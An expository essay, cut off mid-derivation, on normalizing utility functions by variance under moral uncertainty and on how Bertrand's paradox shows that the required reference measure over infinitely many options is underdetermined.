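# Uniform measures and the variance normalization of utilities over infinite outcome spaces

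## Utility scales and normalization by variance

Variance normalization puts several utility functions on a common scale, so that an agent who is unsure which of them is right can average them and act on the result. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, or to every option an agent could choose, with higher numbers for better ones. Economists need a common scale when they add up the preferences of different people. Philosophers need one for moral uncertainty, where someone who gives some credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) to utilitarianism and some to a rival theory has to weigh the two theories against each other. Variance normalization rescales every function to have the same variance, the usual statistical measure of how widely numbers spread around their mean. There are respectable arguments for this method when the list of options is finite and each option counts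 equally. But variance is defined only relative to a weighting of the options, and when there are infinitely many options, it is much less clear how to choose that weighting.

### Why utilities have no common unit

The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. Suppose she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok must have utility 3/4, the expected utility of the lottery. If Amsterdam instead has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, then Bangkok has utility 4. The second function is 4 times the first, plus 1, and both rank every lottery over the three cities in the same order.

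John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that whenever an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), some utility function u represents them through its expected value. They also proved that the only other functions that do so are the positive affine transformations of u, u′ = au + b with a > 0. The preferences therefore determine the ratios of differences in utility, but not the zero or the unit of the scale. On both of the traveller's scales, for example, the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is a third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok.

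This freedom is harmless for an agent with one utility function, but it matters for an agent with several candidate utility functions u₁, u₂, … held with credences p₁, p₂, …. The obvious rule is to choose the option x with the highest credence-weighted sum, p₁u₁(x) + p₂u₂(x) + …, which is known in the literature on moral uncertainty as maximizing expected choice-worthiness. Adding a constant to u₂ doesn't change the ranking, since it shifts every option's sum by the same amount, but multiplying u₂ by a positive constant can. Suppose u₁ gives option A the value 1 and option B the value 0, u₂ gives them 0 and 1, and the credences are 0.6 and 0.4. A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If u₂ is doubled, which leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, B wins by 0.8 to 0.6. The sum therefore has no definite meaning without an exchange rate, the number of units of one function that count as equal to one unit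 of another.

Using each theory's utilities without rescaling them also sets an exchange rate between the theories, and usually a bad one. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average welfare, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. In a case modelled on one in Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an agent in an otherwise empty universe can create one person with welfare 10, or a thousand people with welfare 1 each. The average view scores these options at 10 and 1, and the total view scores them at 10 and 1,000. An agent with 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view gets an expected value of 10 for the single person and 10.99 for the thousand, so she follows the total view despite thinking it almost certainly false. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* also includes an "exponential" utilitarianism, which multiplies average welfare by 2 to the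 power of the population. If the agent could instead create ten thousand people with welfare 1 each, this view would score that option at a number with 3,011 digits, so a credence of one in 10³⁰⁰⁰ in the view would be enough to determine her choice.

If we fix the exchange rate between two theories using cases where they agree, the result depends on which cases we choose. *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord 2020) shows this with the average and total views, where the chosen population size determines which view has more at stake. Raising everybody's welfare by one unit in a world of N people raises the average by 1 and the total by N. If the two views are set to agree about worlds with one person, the total view has eight billion times as much at stake in a world of eight billion. If they are set to agree about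 worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view has over 10⁹⁰ times as much at stake in that same world of eight billion.

The same problem arises with less exotic theories. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In the book's version of prioritarianism, the value of a life is the square root of the years lived. Both theories hold that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but the exchange rate between their units depends on which lives are used to set it. If a drug gives a sixteen-year-old nine more years, the utilitarian gain is 9 and the prioritarian gain is √25 − √16 = 1, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If the same drug goes to someone aged sixty-four, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and the rate is roughly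 17 to 1 (the book rounds to 18).

An AI agent unsure of its objective is in the same position. Suppose its designers supply several candidate reward functions and the agent adds them up, weighting each by its credence. The function with the largest numbers can then determine nearly all of the agent's choices, even at a low credence, and those numbers may be large only because of the scale someone used to write them down.

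### Dividing by the standard deviation

Variance normalization fixes the exchange rates by a formula. Take a list of n options and count each equally. Write μ for the mean of u over the list and σ for its standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

μ = (1/n) Σ u(x)

σ² = (1/n) Σ (u(x) − μ)²

z(x) = (u(x) − μ) / σ

The agent replaces each candidate utility function u with its normalized version z, then takes the credence-weighted sum. Statisticians call z the standard score and use it to compare quantities with no common unit, such as marks in two different exams.

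The formula removes the arbitrariness that caused the problem, because replacing u with au + b changes the mean to aμ + b and the standard deviation to aσ but leaves z unchanged. Subtracting the mean is only a convenience, since it shifts all options equally. Dividing by the standard deviation sets the relative weights. It makes one unit of u₁ worth σ₂/σ₁ units of u₂, so a function whose values range over millions gets a correspondingly small weight per unit. For a constant function, σ = 0 and the formula is undefined, but such a function cannot affect any decision, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave it as it is.

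Plenty of other statistics would also cancel a and b. One could equalize the gap between best and worst (range normalization), or the gap between the mean and the best. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli both concluded from this abundance that picking any one of them is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply with a standard for choosing, which they call equal say: candidate utility functions held with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. Even in this loose form the standard rules some methods out. Take a theory on which most options are about equally good and a few are terrible, and turn it upside down, so that a few are wonderful. The two are mirror images and ought to get the same scale. Equalizing the gap between mean and best gives them different ones; equalizing variance does not. (Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the three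 authors, nonetheless finds the mean-to-best gap the most appealing, since moving the world from a random result to the best one is more or less what an agent is for.)

Sepielli objects to giving theories equal say, because one can be unfair to a person but hardly to a theory, and if little is at stake according to some theory, the agent should represent it that way. MacAskill and colleagues grant this wherever there is a fact about how two theories compare. They defend equal say for the remaining cases, where "more is at stake on this theory than on that one" has no meaning but the agent still has to act. This defence seems right, but it supports equal say only as a rule for acting when theories can't be compared, and gives no reason to think that equal say discovers the true comparisons where they exist. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord report that they disagree on whether it could do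 more.

### Two arguments from equal say to equal variance

The first argument is geometrical. A constant function has no influence, and shrinking any function towards a constant reduces its influence, so one might measure a function's influence by its distance to the nearest constant function.

On n options, a utility function is a list of n numbers, and so a point in n-dimensional space. The constant functions (c, c, …, c) form a straight line through the origin. To find the point on the line nearest to u, choose c so as to minimize Σ (u(x) − c)². The derivative with respect to c is −2 Σ (u(x) − c), which is zero exactly when c is the mean μ. The distance from u to the line is therefore

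d = √( Σ (u(x) − μ)² ) = √n · σ.

Two functions on the same n options are equally far from the line of constant functions exactly when they have the same standard deviation, and hence the same variance. In the article's example, three theories assign two options the values (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1). Their standard deviations are 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their distances from the line are 3.54, 0.71 and 2.12. If these values are used without normalization, the first theory has five times as much influence as the second.

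The published proof drops the √n and equates the distance with the standard deviation outright. While n is fixed and finite nothing hangs on this, since the same factor multiplies every function's distance. It starts to matter when n varies. Imagine an agent equally likely to face a menu of two options or a menu of eight. One function has variance 1 on the small menu and is constant on the large one; a second function is the other way round. Their expected variances are equal, but their expected squared distances are 1 and 4. And as n grows without limit, every function with a standard deviation of 1 ends up infinitely far from the line, so distance no longer tells anything apart. The repair is to attach to each option a weight m(x), with weights that sum to 1. The squared distance from u to the constant c is then

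Σ m(x)(u(x) − c)² = σ² + (μ − c)²,

where μ and σ² are now the weighted mean and variance. Its smallest value is σ² exactly, with no stray factor. But the weights have become part of the definition of distance, which means that geometry cannot be what supplies them.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the argument also depends on using straight-line distance, which is one choice among many. Measuring distance by the sum of the absolute differences would lead to equalizing the mean absolute deviation from the median, and measuring it by the largest single difference would lead to equalizing the range. They point out that only straight-line distance treats all directions in the space alike, but concede that the choice is partly a matter of mathematical taste.

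Their second argument uses an analogy with voting. A voter's power is the probability that her vote decides the result, assuming that all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. The analogue for a utility function u is the effect of giving it slightly more credence. Let S be the sum of the utility functions weighted by the agent's existing credences, and shift a small credence p to u, so that she now maximizes (1 − p)S + pu. Suppose that for two options A and B, u(A) exceeds u(B) by g. The shift reverses the agent's ranking of them only if S(B) exceeds S(A) by less than pg/(1 − p). If an observer doesn't know S and has a smooth probability distribution over S(A) − S(B), her probability for a reversal is roughly proportional to pg.

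The authors argue that equal say depends on how much is at stake as well as on the chance of being decisive. Under utilitarianism, for example, getting one's way over a pinprick counts for less than getting one's way over a million deaths. If only the chance of being decisive mattered, equal say would mean equalizing the average of g over pairs of options, which the authors call mean absolute difference normalization. But when the extra credence reverses the ranking, the improvement according to u is also g, so the expected improvement is proportional to g². For two options drawn independently, the average of g² is twice the variance. Since g needs a unit, the authors measure the improvement on the same normalized scale that the agent uses to decide. With that choice, variance normalization is the only method that gives every function the same impact.

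This argument seems the stronger of the two because it ties "say" to what happens in decisions, while the first ties it to a picture. But it also needs more assumptions. The proof requires that shuffling the labels of the options not change the observer's probabilities, and that the presence of one option on a menu carry no information about which others are there. The second condition hardly holds for real menus, since a doctor who can prescribe one drug can usually prescribe its competitor. The theorem covers a countable stock of options, from which the agent meets finite menus, and is only conjectured to extend further. The averaging weights each pair by the probability that its members turn up in a decision, so this argument, too, takes a weighting of the options as given.

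### Splitting an option

How much the weighting matters is easy to see on a short list. *Moral Uncertainty* has an example with four options and two theories, already on a common scale:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have mean 10. The squared deviations are 64, 36, 16 and 100 for the first and 0, 36, 36 and 144 for the second. Each set adds up to 216, so each variance is 54. Now the agent notices that there are two ways of doing D, which differ only in something irrelevant on both theories, such as whether a switch is flicked to the left or to the right. The list now has five items, with D′ and D″ both at 0 on the first theory and at 22 on the second. The means move to 8 and 12.4, and the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. To make the variances equal again, the agent has to scale down the utilities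 of theory 2 by about 5% relative to those of theory 1.

That is enough to change her choice. Suppose she has 39% credence in theory 1 and 61% in theory 2. On the four-item list, A scores 13.12 and D scores 13.42, so she chooses D. On the five-item list, after renormalizing, she chooses A. The shift can also be much larger than 5%. If B and C each come in a hundred versions, the standard deviations become about 5.1 for theory 1 and 1.3 for theory 2, because B and C have the same utility under theory 2 and now make up nearly the whole list. One unit of theory 2 then counts for almost four units of theory 1, and this ratio grows without bound as B and C are split more finely.

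Such duplicates don't affect range normalization, as Armstrong notes, because adding a copy of an existing policy never changes a function's best or worst value. They do affect every other method he compares, including variance normalization. MacAskill and colleagues answer that variance normalization was incomplete as first stated because it lacked a measure. A probability measure is a function that assigns a non-negative number to each subset of the options (strictly, to each subset in some suitable collection). It assigns 0 to the empty set and 1 to the whole set, and the number for the union of two disjoint sets is the sum of their numbers. Mathematicians normally require the same for countably many disjoint sets, a condition called countable additivity. Here the numbers represent the sizes of sets of options and, despite the measure's name, need not express how likely anything is.

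With a measure in place, the mean and variance weight each option by its size. If A, B, C and D each have size 1/4, dividing D into D′ and D″ splits its 1/4 between them, evenly or unevenly. Their sizes still total 1/4, so the values 0 and 22 keep the same weight, both means stay at 10, and both variances stay at 54.

So the measure makes the answer consistent under splitting, but it does not explain why D had a size of 1/4 to begin with. An agent who had started from the five-item list and counted its items equally would have given D a size of 2/5, and the variances 59.2 and 66.2 would have been just as stable under further splitting as 54 and 54 are. The sizes have to come from outside the formula. From here on, "reference measure" means the probability measure that an agent uses to assign them.

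Narrow normalization covers only the options in the present decision, while broad normalization covers every option the agent might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that narrow normalization can lead to cyclic choices. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in a theory that ranks C over B over A, 0.3 in one that ranks A over C over B, and 0.3 in one that ranks B over A over C. When only two options are available, any narrow method gives each theory the same gap between them, so the option favoured by theories with more total credence wins. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore favour broad normalization. *Moral Uncertainty*, which shares two of its three authors with their article, tentatively favours narrow normalization. One of its two main reasons is that an agent can hardly know where a given act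 ranks among all conceivable acts. But even narrow normalization can involve infinitely many options, as when someone decides how much of her income to give away and faces a continuum of amounts.

A measure can be defined over infinitely many options, at least formally. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of an endless series of options with sizes 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. They also count it in favour of the variance that it can exist for theories with no best or worst option, such as total utilitarianism, provided that extreme values become rare fast enough. Both points assume that a measure has already been chosen. The main objection to the proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* is that the variance needs a measure when there are infinitely many possible options, and there is no obvious principled way to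 choose one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose the agent's fundamental prior, the credences she has before any evidence, but say little about what it should look like. With a list of four items, counting each equally picks out a measure, though a disputable one. A continuum of donations or an endless range of possible populations comes with no such list, which leaves open which measure the agent should use there and what would make it the right one.

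## Bertrand's paradox and the attempts to resolve it

The natural way to extend "count each item equally" to a continuum is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to discriminate between them. Jakob Bernoulli called it insufficient reason, and John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in 1921. Most people apply it without thinking when they give each face of a die a probability of 1/6. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued that the principle leads to contradictions when there are infinitely many possibilities. People have been proposing resolutions ever since, most recently in November 2026.

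Assigning equal probabilities takes some care even on a finite list. Caputo and Buonocore (2025), in *On Bertrand's Paradox and a Bridge Between the Principle of Indifference and the Frequentist Probability*, discuss Keynes's example of someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book. It is either red or not red, so she gives red 1/2. By the same reasoning she gives black 1/2 and blue 1/2, so three incompatible possibilities have a total probability of 3/2. The usual repair is to list all the colours and count each once. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that this does not fully remove the difficulty, since the items on a finite list may not be the right ones to treat equally. (The agent who noticed that there were two ways of doing option D had that problem.) A finite list does at least have items to count, whereas on a continuum equal treatment gives every point a probability of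 zero, and every interval divides into smaller ones, so there is no finest list of intervals to count instead.

Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, explains that in such a case the principle needs a measure of size, μ, on the set X of possibilities. Each subset A then gets probability P(A) = μ(A)/μ(X), so subsets of equal size get equal probability. For a random number between 2 and 4, the familiar μ is length, and the interval from 2 to 2.5 gets probability 1/4. μ cannot be derived from the principle itself, just as it cannot be derived from the formula for the variance.

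### One chord, three probabilities

Bertrand's shortest example, as translated in Futility Closet's *Bertrand's Paradox* (2017), is about a random number between 0 and 100. The chance that it exceeds 50 seems to be 1/2. But the number exceeds 50 exactly when its square exceeds 2,500, and if the square is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10,000, the chance is 3/4.

His best-known example asks for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. (Bertrand actually asked for the chance that it is shorter, but nearly everybody since has put it the other way round.) If the circle has radius R, a chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(R² − d²), and the triangle's side has length √3·R. So the chord is longer exactly when d is less than R/2. Bertrand applied the principle in three ways:

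1. Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle. The angle between the chord and the tangent at that point can be anything from 0° to 180°, and the two sides of the triangle that meet there divide this range into three parts of 60° each. The chord is longer when it falls in the middle part. If all angles are equally likely, the chance is 1/3.
2. Fix the direction of the chord and let it slide along the radius perpendicular to it. The chord is longer when it crosses the inner half of the radius. If all distances from the centre are equally likely, the chance is 1/2.
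3. Choose the chord by its midpoint. The longer chords have midpoints inside a circle of radius R/2, which has a quarter of the area of the original. If equal areas are equally likely to contain the midpoint, the chance is 1/4.

The first two methods cover only some of the chords, but rotating the circle produces all the others without changing the proportion of longer ones. Shackel rejects the third method because all the diameters share one midpoint, so infinitely many chords are represented by a single point with no area. This objection seems weak, since the other two methods also give the set of diameters a probability of zero. Even if the third method were rejected, the first two would still give different probabilities, 1/3 and 1/2.

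Two later puzzles have the same form. Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and asked how likely it is that a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm. Richard von Mises considered a mixture of wine and water with at most three times as much of either liquid as of the other, and asked how likely it is that there is at most twice as much wine as water.

| Quantity with a uniform distribution | Range | Condition | Probability |
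| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge of the cube (cm) | 0 to 2 | at most 1 | 1/2 |
| Area of a face (cm²) | 0 to 4 | at most 1 | 1/4 |
| Volume (cm³) | 0 to 8 | at most 1 | 1/8 |
| Ratio of wine to water | 1/3 to 3 | at most 2 | 5/8 |
| Ratio of water to wine | 1/3 to 3 | at least 1/2 | 15/16 |

The last two rows come from (2 − 1/3)/(3 − 1/3) and (3 − 1/2)/(3 − 1/3). In each puzzle, the conditions describe the same event in different ways.

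### Why a flat density does not stay flat

One rule of calculus accounts for all of these results. Suppose that a quantity x has probability density f(x), so that a small interval of width dx around x has probability f(x)dx. Let y = g(x) be another way to describe the same thing, where g is smooth and increasing. The small interval becomes an interval of width g′(x)dx around y, and it still has the same probability. The density of y is therefore

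h(y) = f(x) / g′(x).

If f is constant, then h is constant only when g′ is constant, so g must be linear. Switching from centimetres to inches therefore keeps a uniform density uniform, but switching from edges to volumes does not. If the edge s is uniform between 0 and 2 cm, f is 1/2. The volume s³ has derivative 3s², so its density is 1/(6s²), which is 1/6 per cubic centimetre for cubes with 1 cm edges and 1/24 for cubes with 2 cm edges. Uniform volumes instead favour longer edges, giving an edge density of 3s²/8 that rises from 0 at s = 0 to 1.5 at s = 2.

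Edge, area and volume are only three of infinitely many choices. If s^k has a uniform distribution, for any positive k, then the chance that the edge is at most half its maximum is (1/2)^k. This chance approaches 0 as k grows and 1 as k shrinks towards 0, so every probability strictly between 0 and 1 is correct under some parametrization.

Bertrand's chords pose the same puzzle in geometric form. Let t = d/R be the chord's distance from the centre as a fraction of the radius. Method 1 makes arcsin t uniform, method 2 makes t uniform, and method 3 makes t² uniform, because area grows with the square of the radius. A chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle when t is below 1/2, which has probability 1/3 under method 1, 1/2 under method 2, and 1/4 under method 3. Rotating the circle leaves all three distributions unchanged. According to *The Principles of Probability*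 (2025), that symmetry is all the principle of indifference requires here, so the principle also permits many distributions that Bertrand never considered. On this reading, the principle doesn't contradict itself, but it doesn't determine a single probability. The same principle governs how much weight each region of outcomes gets in the mean and variance of a utility function.

### Jaynes's argument from symmetry

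The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that Bertrand's question has exactly one answer, 1/2. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he pictures someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. He proposes applying indifference to problems instead of events, so that two problems about which we have the same information must get the same probabilities. Bertrand's question doesn't specify which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or where it lies, so its answer, if it has one, cannot depend on any of these.

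Let f be the probability per unit area that the chord's midpoint lies at a given point. Since the observer may face in any direction, f can depend only on the distance r from the centre.

Now draw a smaller circle with the same centre. A straw that crosses it also crosses the large circle, and the two chords have the same midpoint. The probabilities for the small circle are therefore those for the large one, conditional on the midpoint lying inside the small one. But the small problem should also be a scaled-down copy of the large one, and only densities of the form

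f(r) = q·r^(q−2) / (2πR^q), with q > 0,

meet both demands. The chance of a longer chord is then (1/2)^q, with q = 1 for method 2 and q = 2 for method 3. Method 1 drops out at this point. If the angles are uniform on one circle, they are not uniform on a smaller circle inside it.

To determine q, Jaynes moves the circle sideways by a small distance b. A straw that crosses the circle in both positions forms two chords. If the midpoint of the first chord is at distance r from the original centre, in direction θ, then the midpoint of the second is at distance |r − b cos θ| from the new centre. The same straws produce both sets of midpoints, so corresponding regions of midpoints must have the same probability. A small region has probability proportional to r^(q−1) dr dθ, so r^(q−1) must equal |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) for all r and θ. This is true only if q = 1, which gives the answer 1/2.

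Jaynes and Charles Tyler then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths of the 128 chords they obtained fitted the predicted distribution very closely. The argument is convincing for straws, because any other distribution of chords would have to differ between two circles a short distance apart, and a person who can barely hit the circle could hardly arrange that. But it requires long straws. *Bertrand's paradox* (Di Porto, Crosignani, Ciattoni and colleagues, 2010) analyses a finite straw that must cross the circumference twice, and a short straw rarely spans a long chord. If all positions and directions are equally likely, the chance of a chord longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is about 0.10 for a straw as long as the diameter and 0.43 for one twice as long. It approaches 1/2 only for much longer straws.

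Shackel objects that the sideways step answers a narrower question than Bertrand's. Bertrand asked about any circle, and did not add the condition that a chord in one circle fixes a chord along the same line in the circle next to it. Long straws do connect neighbouring circles in this way, but using straws is one particular way of choosing chords, and Bertrand did not specify how to choose them.

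Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, illustrates this by applying the same three symmetries to other procedures. In one, each straw is mounted on a dart that lands somewhere in the circle, and the straw swivels until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If the circle had been slightly to one side, the dart would still have landed in the same place, so the midpoint would be the same but the chord would be different. A tossed straw would instead have stayed on the same line, which changes the chord's midpoint. For the darts, invariance under sideways movement therefore requires a constant density of midpoints over the circle, which gives q = 2 and a chance of 1/4.

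One can also get a probability of 1/3. An experimenter spins a needle at the centre of the circle to pick a point on the circumference, walks there, and spins it again to pick the direction of the chord. The procedure depends only on angles, so the circle's size is irrelevant. Its position is also arbitrary, although the experimenter must know it before starting. Nothing determines which way she faces at either spin, so both angles must be uniformly distributed.

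Drory tested a variant of this by standing a pointed stick on the circumference of a circle and letting it fall. In 700 attempts the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of the resulting chords were longer than the triangle's side, a proportion of 0.339. With 363 chords the standard error is about 0.025, so the result agrees with 1/3 and is far from 1/2. Like the broom-straw experiment, this one confirms the calculation for its own procedure, but neither can establish what "at random" meant in Bertrand's question. Drory concludes that Jaynes's method is useful for finding the distribution once someone has chosen a procedure, but cannot determine which procedure to use. I think this is the right assessment of the method as a general solution.

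Jaynes admitted that his method fails for the wine and water problem, because so much is unspecified that no distribution satisfies every invariance one could ask for. He suggested calling such problems overdetermined. The cube factory problem, by contrast, has too few invariances to determine a distribution. Suppose that the cubes with edges of up to 1 cm must be distributed like a scaled-down copy of the factory's whole output. Then the chance that an edge is at most half the maximum is (1/2)^q for some q, as with the chords. Invariance under moving the circle sideways fixes q for the chords, but the cubes have no corresponding invariance, so q remains undetermined. Uniform distributions over edge length, face area and volume all satisfy the scaling requirement.

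### Naming the procedure

Bertrand concluded that the question is ill posed, because "at random" is not a sufficient instruction when there are infinitely many cases. Louis Marinoff defended a version of this view in 1994, distinguishing seven questions about random chords, each with its own answer. Caputo and Buonocore defend another version, holding that a probability problem must begin with a random device that determines the possible results. For example, a straw that pivots on a fixed point of the circumference gives a probability of 1/3, and a straw that slides parallel to itself gives 1/2.

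In Caputo and Buonocore's third device, one straw turns about the centre of the circle while a second slides along it, and the chord's midpoint is where the second straw stops. They assign equal probability to equal areas, which gives 1/4. But if the second straw is equally likely to stop anywhere along the first, as they assume for the sliding straw in the previous device, then the distance from the centre is uniform and the answer is 1/2. To get 1/4, the straw would have to stop near the rim more often than near the centre. This suggests that even describing the apparatus may not be enough, because the description leaves open which of its movements is uniform. One would also need to know how the apparatus behaves.

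Van Fraassen raised a more basic objection. The principle of indifference was supposed to make an incompletely described problem definite, and it fails to do so if somebody has to tell us which quantity is uniformly distributed. Shackel adds that we can sensibly ask about random choice in general, just as we can ask the way to the river when there are several routes. The principle is meant to deal with ignorance, which includes not knowing the procedure for choosing.

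One could also be indifferent between the procedures for choosing a chord, and average their answers. Shackel calls this idea meta-indifference and argues that it leads to a regress. Averaging over all the probability measures on the chords requires a measure on the set of those measures. That set has no more of a natural measure than the set of chords does, and different choices give different averages.

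Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, are more optimistic. They split the paradox into an "easy" problem, which is to specify exactly what is randomized, and a "hard" one, which they solve by applying indifference to the ways of selecting a chord. But in *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026), Sassoli de Bianchi proves that no averaging procedure that treats all chords alike can create a measure. It can only be indifferent relative to a measure supplied independently, which for chords comes from the physical specification. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026), a reply to Shackel, draws on the same results. The two sides seem to have converged on the need for an independent measure, though they still disagree about whether the paradox has a solution.

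With cubes and chords, one could at least find out the missing facts by visiting the factory or watching the straws. It is much less clear what the corresponding facts would be for a reference measure, since no machine produces the amounts of money a person could give away.

### Wine and water

Mikkelson (2004) tries to find a unique answer within the wine and water puzzle. Because a ratio depends on two amounts, Mikkelson applies the principle of indifference to the amounts. A litre of the mixture contains between 1/4 and 3/4 of a litre of wine, and it has at most twice as much wine as water if the wine comes to no more than 2/3 of a litre. The chance of this is (2/3 − 1/4)/(3/4 − 1/4) = 5/6. Starting from the amount of water also gives 5/6, so the contradiction between 5/8 and 15/16 disappears.

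This solution has the advantage of treating the two liquids alike, since nothing in the puzzle favours either, but other distributions do so too. For example, if the logarithm of the ratio is uniform, swapping wine and water also makes no difference, and the chance is ln 6/ln 9, or about 0.82. Burock (2005), in *Indifference, Sample Space, and the Wine/Water Paradox*, presents several more solutions and concludes that it is meaningless to talk about the probability of an event apart from a particular sample space.

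Mikkelson's answer also corresponds to one way of preparing the drink, in which the total volume is fixed and the share of wine is uniformly distributed. If a waiter instead starts with a litre of water and adds between a third of a litre and three litres of wine, with every amount equally likely, the answer is 5/8. If he starts with a litre of wine and adds water in the same way, the answer is 15/16. It is also hard to see how the solution would carry over to the cubes, which have no second ingredient to provide the symmetry.

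More recent proposals add further assumptions. Parker and Jeynes (2023), in *A Maximum Entropy Resolution to the Wine/Water Paradox*, use the maximum entropy principle, which selects the most spread-out distribution compatible with what one knows. They add information from Benford's law, a regularity observed in the leading digits of many collections of numbers, so their solution no longer rests on ignorance alone. Chechile (2023), in *Bertrand's Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, applies maximum entropy to the chords after identifying the primary variable, and gets a value that matches none of Bertrand's three. Shackel and Rowbottom, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, conclude that maximum entropy handles the chords no better than indifference does and leads to an additional paradox.

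### Replies that give up a single number

The solutions of Jaynes, Marinoff, and Caputo and Buonocore all depend on physical facts about how the chord was produced, and Mikkelson's answer is right for only some ways of mixing the drink. Other replies don't depend on such facts, but they don't give a single probability.

In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) deny that the paradox refutes the principle of indifference. They work with spaces that have a suitable group of symmetries, such as the rotations of a circle, and take indifference to mean using the one probability measure that those symmetries leave unchanged. In their view, the paradox instead refutes what they call labelling invariance, the separate assumption that whenever we relabel the possibilities one for one, the uniform measure under the old labels matches the uniform measure under the new ones.

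The cube example illustrates Gyenis and Rédei's point. If edges are uniformly distributed, then "the edge is at most 1 cm" has probability 1/2, and so does "the volume is at most 1 cm³", because they are the same event. We get 1/8 only if we replace this measure with a uniform measure on volumes. The two measures give different probability models, and neither contains a contradiction. This diagnosis of the paradox is correct and useful, but someone who has to bet on the next cube still needs to choose a model. Gyenis and Rédei concede that no way of specifying the principle's content could guarantee accurate predictions.

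In *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (2024), Shackel maintains that the principle of indifference is a necessary truth, since it makes no sense for events to have different epistemic probabilities when we have no epistemic reason to discriminate between them. Yet the principle implies that 1/3 = 1/2 = 1/4, so he considers the paradox genuine. His book *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2024) offers a solution that he regards as close in spirit to Bertrand's. In this solution, a more general epistemic principle limits the cases to which the principle of indifference applies, and outside those cases an agent gets no probabilities from indifference.

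Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, keeps the principle of indifference but drops the requirement that degrees of belief be probabilities. Norton argues that someone in complete ignorance should have the same degree of belief in every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible, and also in each of its parts. They should believe "the edge is at most 1 cm" exactly as much as "the edge is at most half a centimetre". These degrees of belief stay the same whether the outcomes are described by edge, area or volume, so changing the description creates no inconsistency. But they don't form a probability distribution, because the degrees of belief in separate parts don't add up to the degree of belief in the whole. Without a distribution, there is no mean or variance.

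Imprecise credence is a compromise that represents the agent's state of belief by a set of probability distributions. If the set contains the uniform distributions for edge, area and volume, her credence that the edge is at most 1 cm ranges from 1/8 to 1/2. But it is hard to justify including only these three. If the set includes a uniform distribution for every power of the edge, the range covers everything between 0 and 1, and the agent has no opinion. She also learns poorly from evidence. If the cubes are independent draws from a fixed distribution under each member of the set, then measuring a thousand cubes doesn't change the probabilities that any member assigns to the next one. The agent would need another rule for discarding members that fit the data badly.

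Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, objects to wide intervals on different grounds. Intuitively, confidence in a particular outcome should fall as the number of possible outcomes grows. A detective with a thousand suspects should be less confident that the first one on the list is guilty than a detective with three, but an interval from 0 to 1 is the same for both. This is a good reason to prefer indifference when there is a list of suspects, but it doesn't help with the cubes, where the dispute is over which possibilities to list.

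Variance normalization could use a set of reference measures, but each pair of candidate utility functions would then have a range of exchange rates instead of one. If the best option differs between the ends of that range, the agent would still need some way to choose an option.

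## How a change of description changes the weight of each utility function

The choice of reference measure matters because reasonable measures can lead to different decisions. We can show this with a cube like those in the factory puzzle, and then use a short argument to find how far apart the decisions can be.

Suppose an agent has to choose a cubic plinth for a gallery, with side x from 0 to 1 metre. She gives equal credence to two utility functions: u = x, on which a taller plinth is better, and v = −x², on which a plinth that covers more floor is worse. She would choose x = 1 if she were certain of u, and x = 0 if she were certain of v.

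### Three descriptions of one cube

Writing sd for the standard deviation, variance normalization tells her to maximize

x/sd(x) − x²/sd(x²).

(The means are constants, so they drop out, and the minus sign in v doesn't affect its standard deviation.) The derivative is 1/sd(x) − 2x/sd(x²), which is zero at

x = r/2, where r = sd(x²)/sd(x).

The number r is the exchange rate: one unit of u counts for as much as r units of v. To calculate it she needs a reference measure. Take the measures that make some power of the side, x^k, uniform. By the change-of-variables rule, x then has density kx^(k−1), and the mean of x^m is k/(k + m). So

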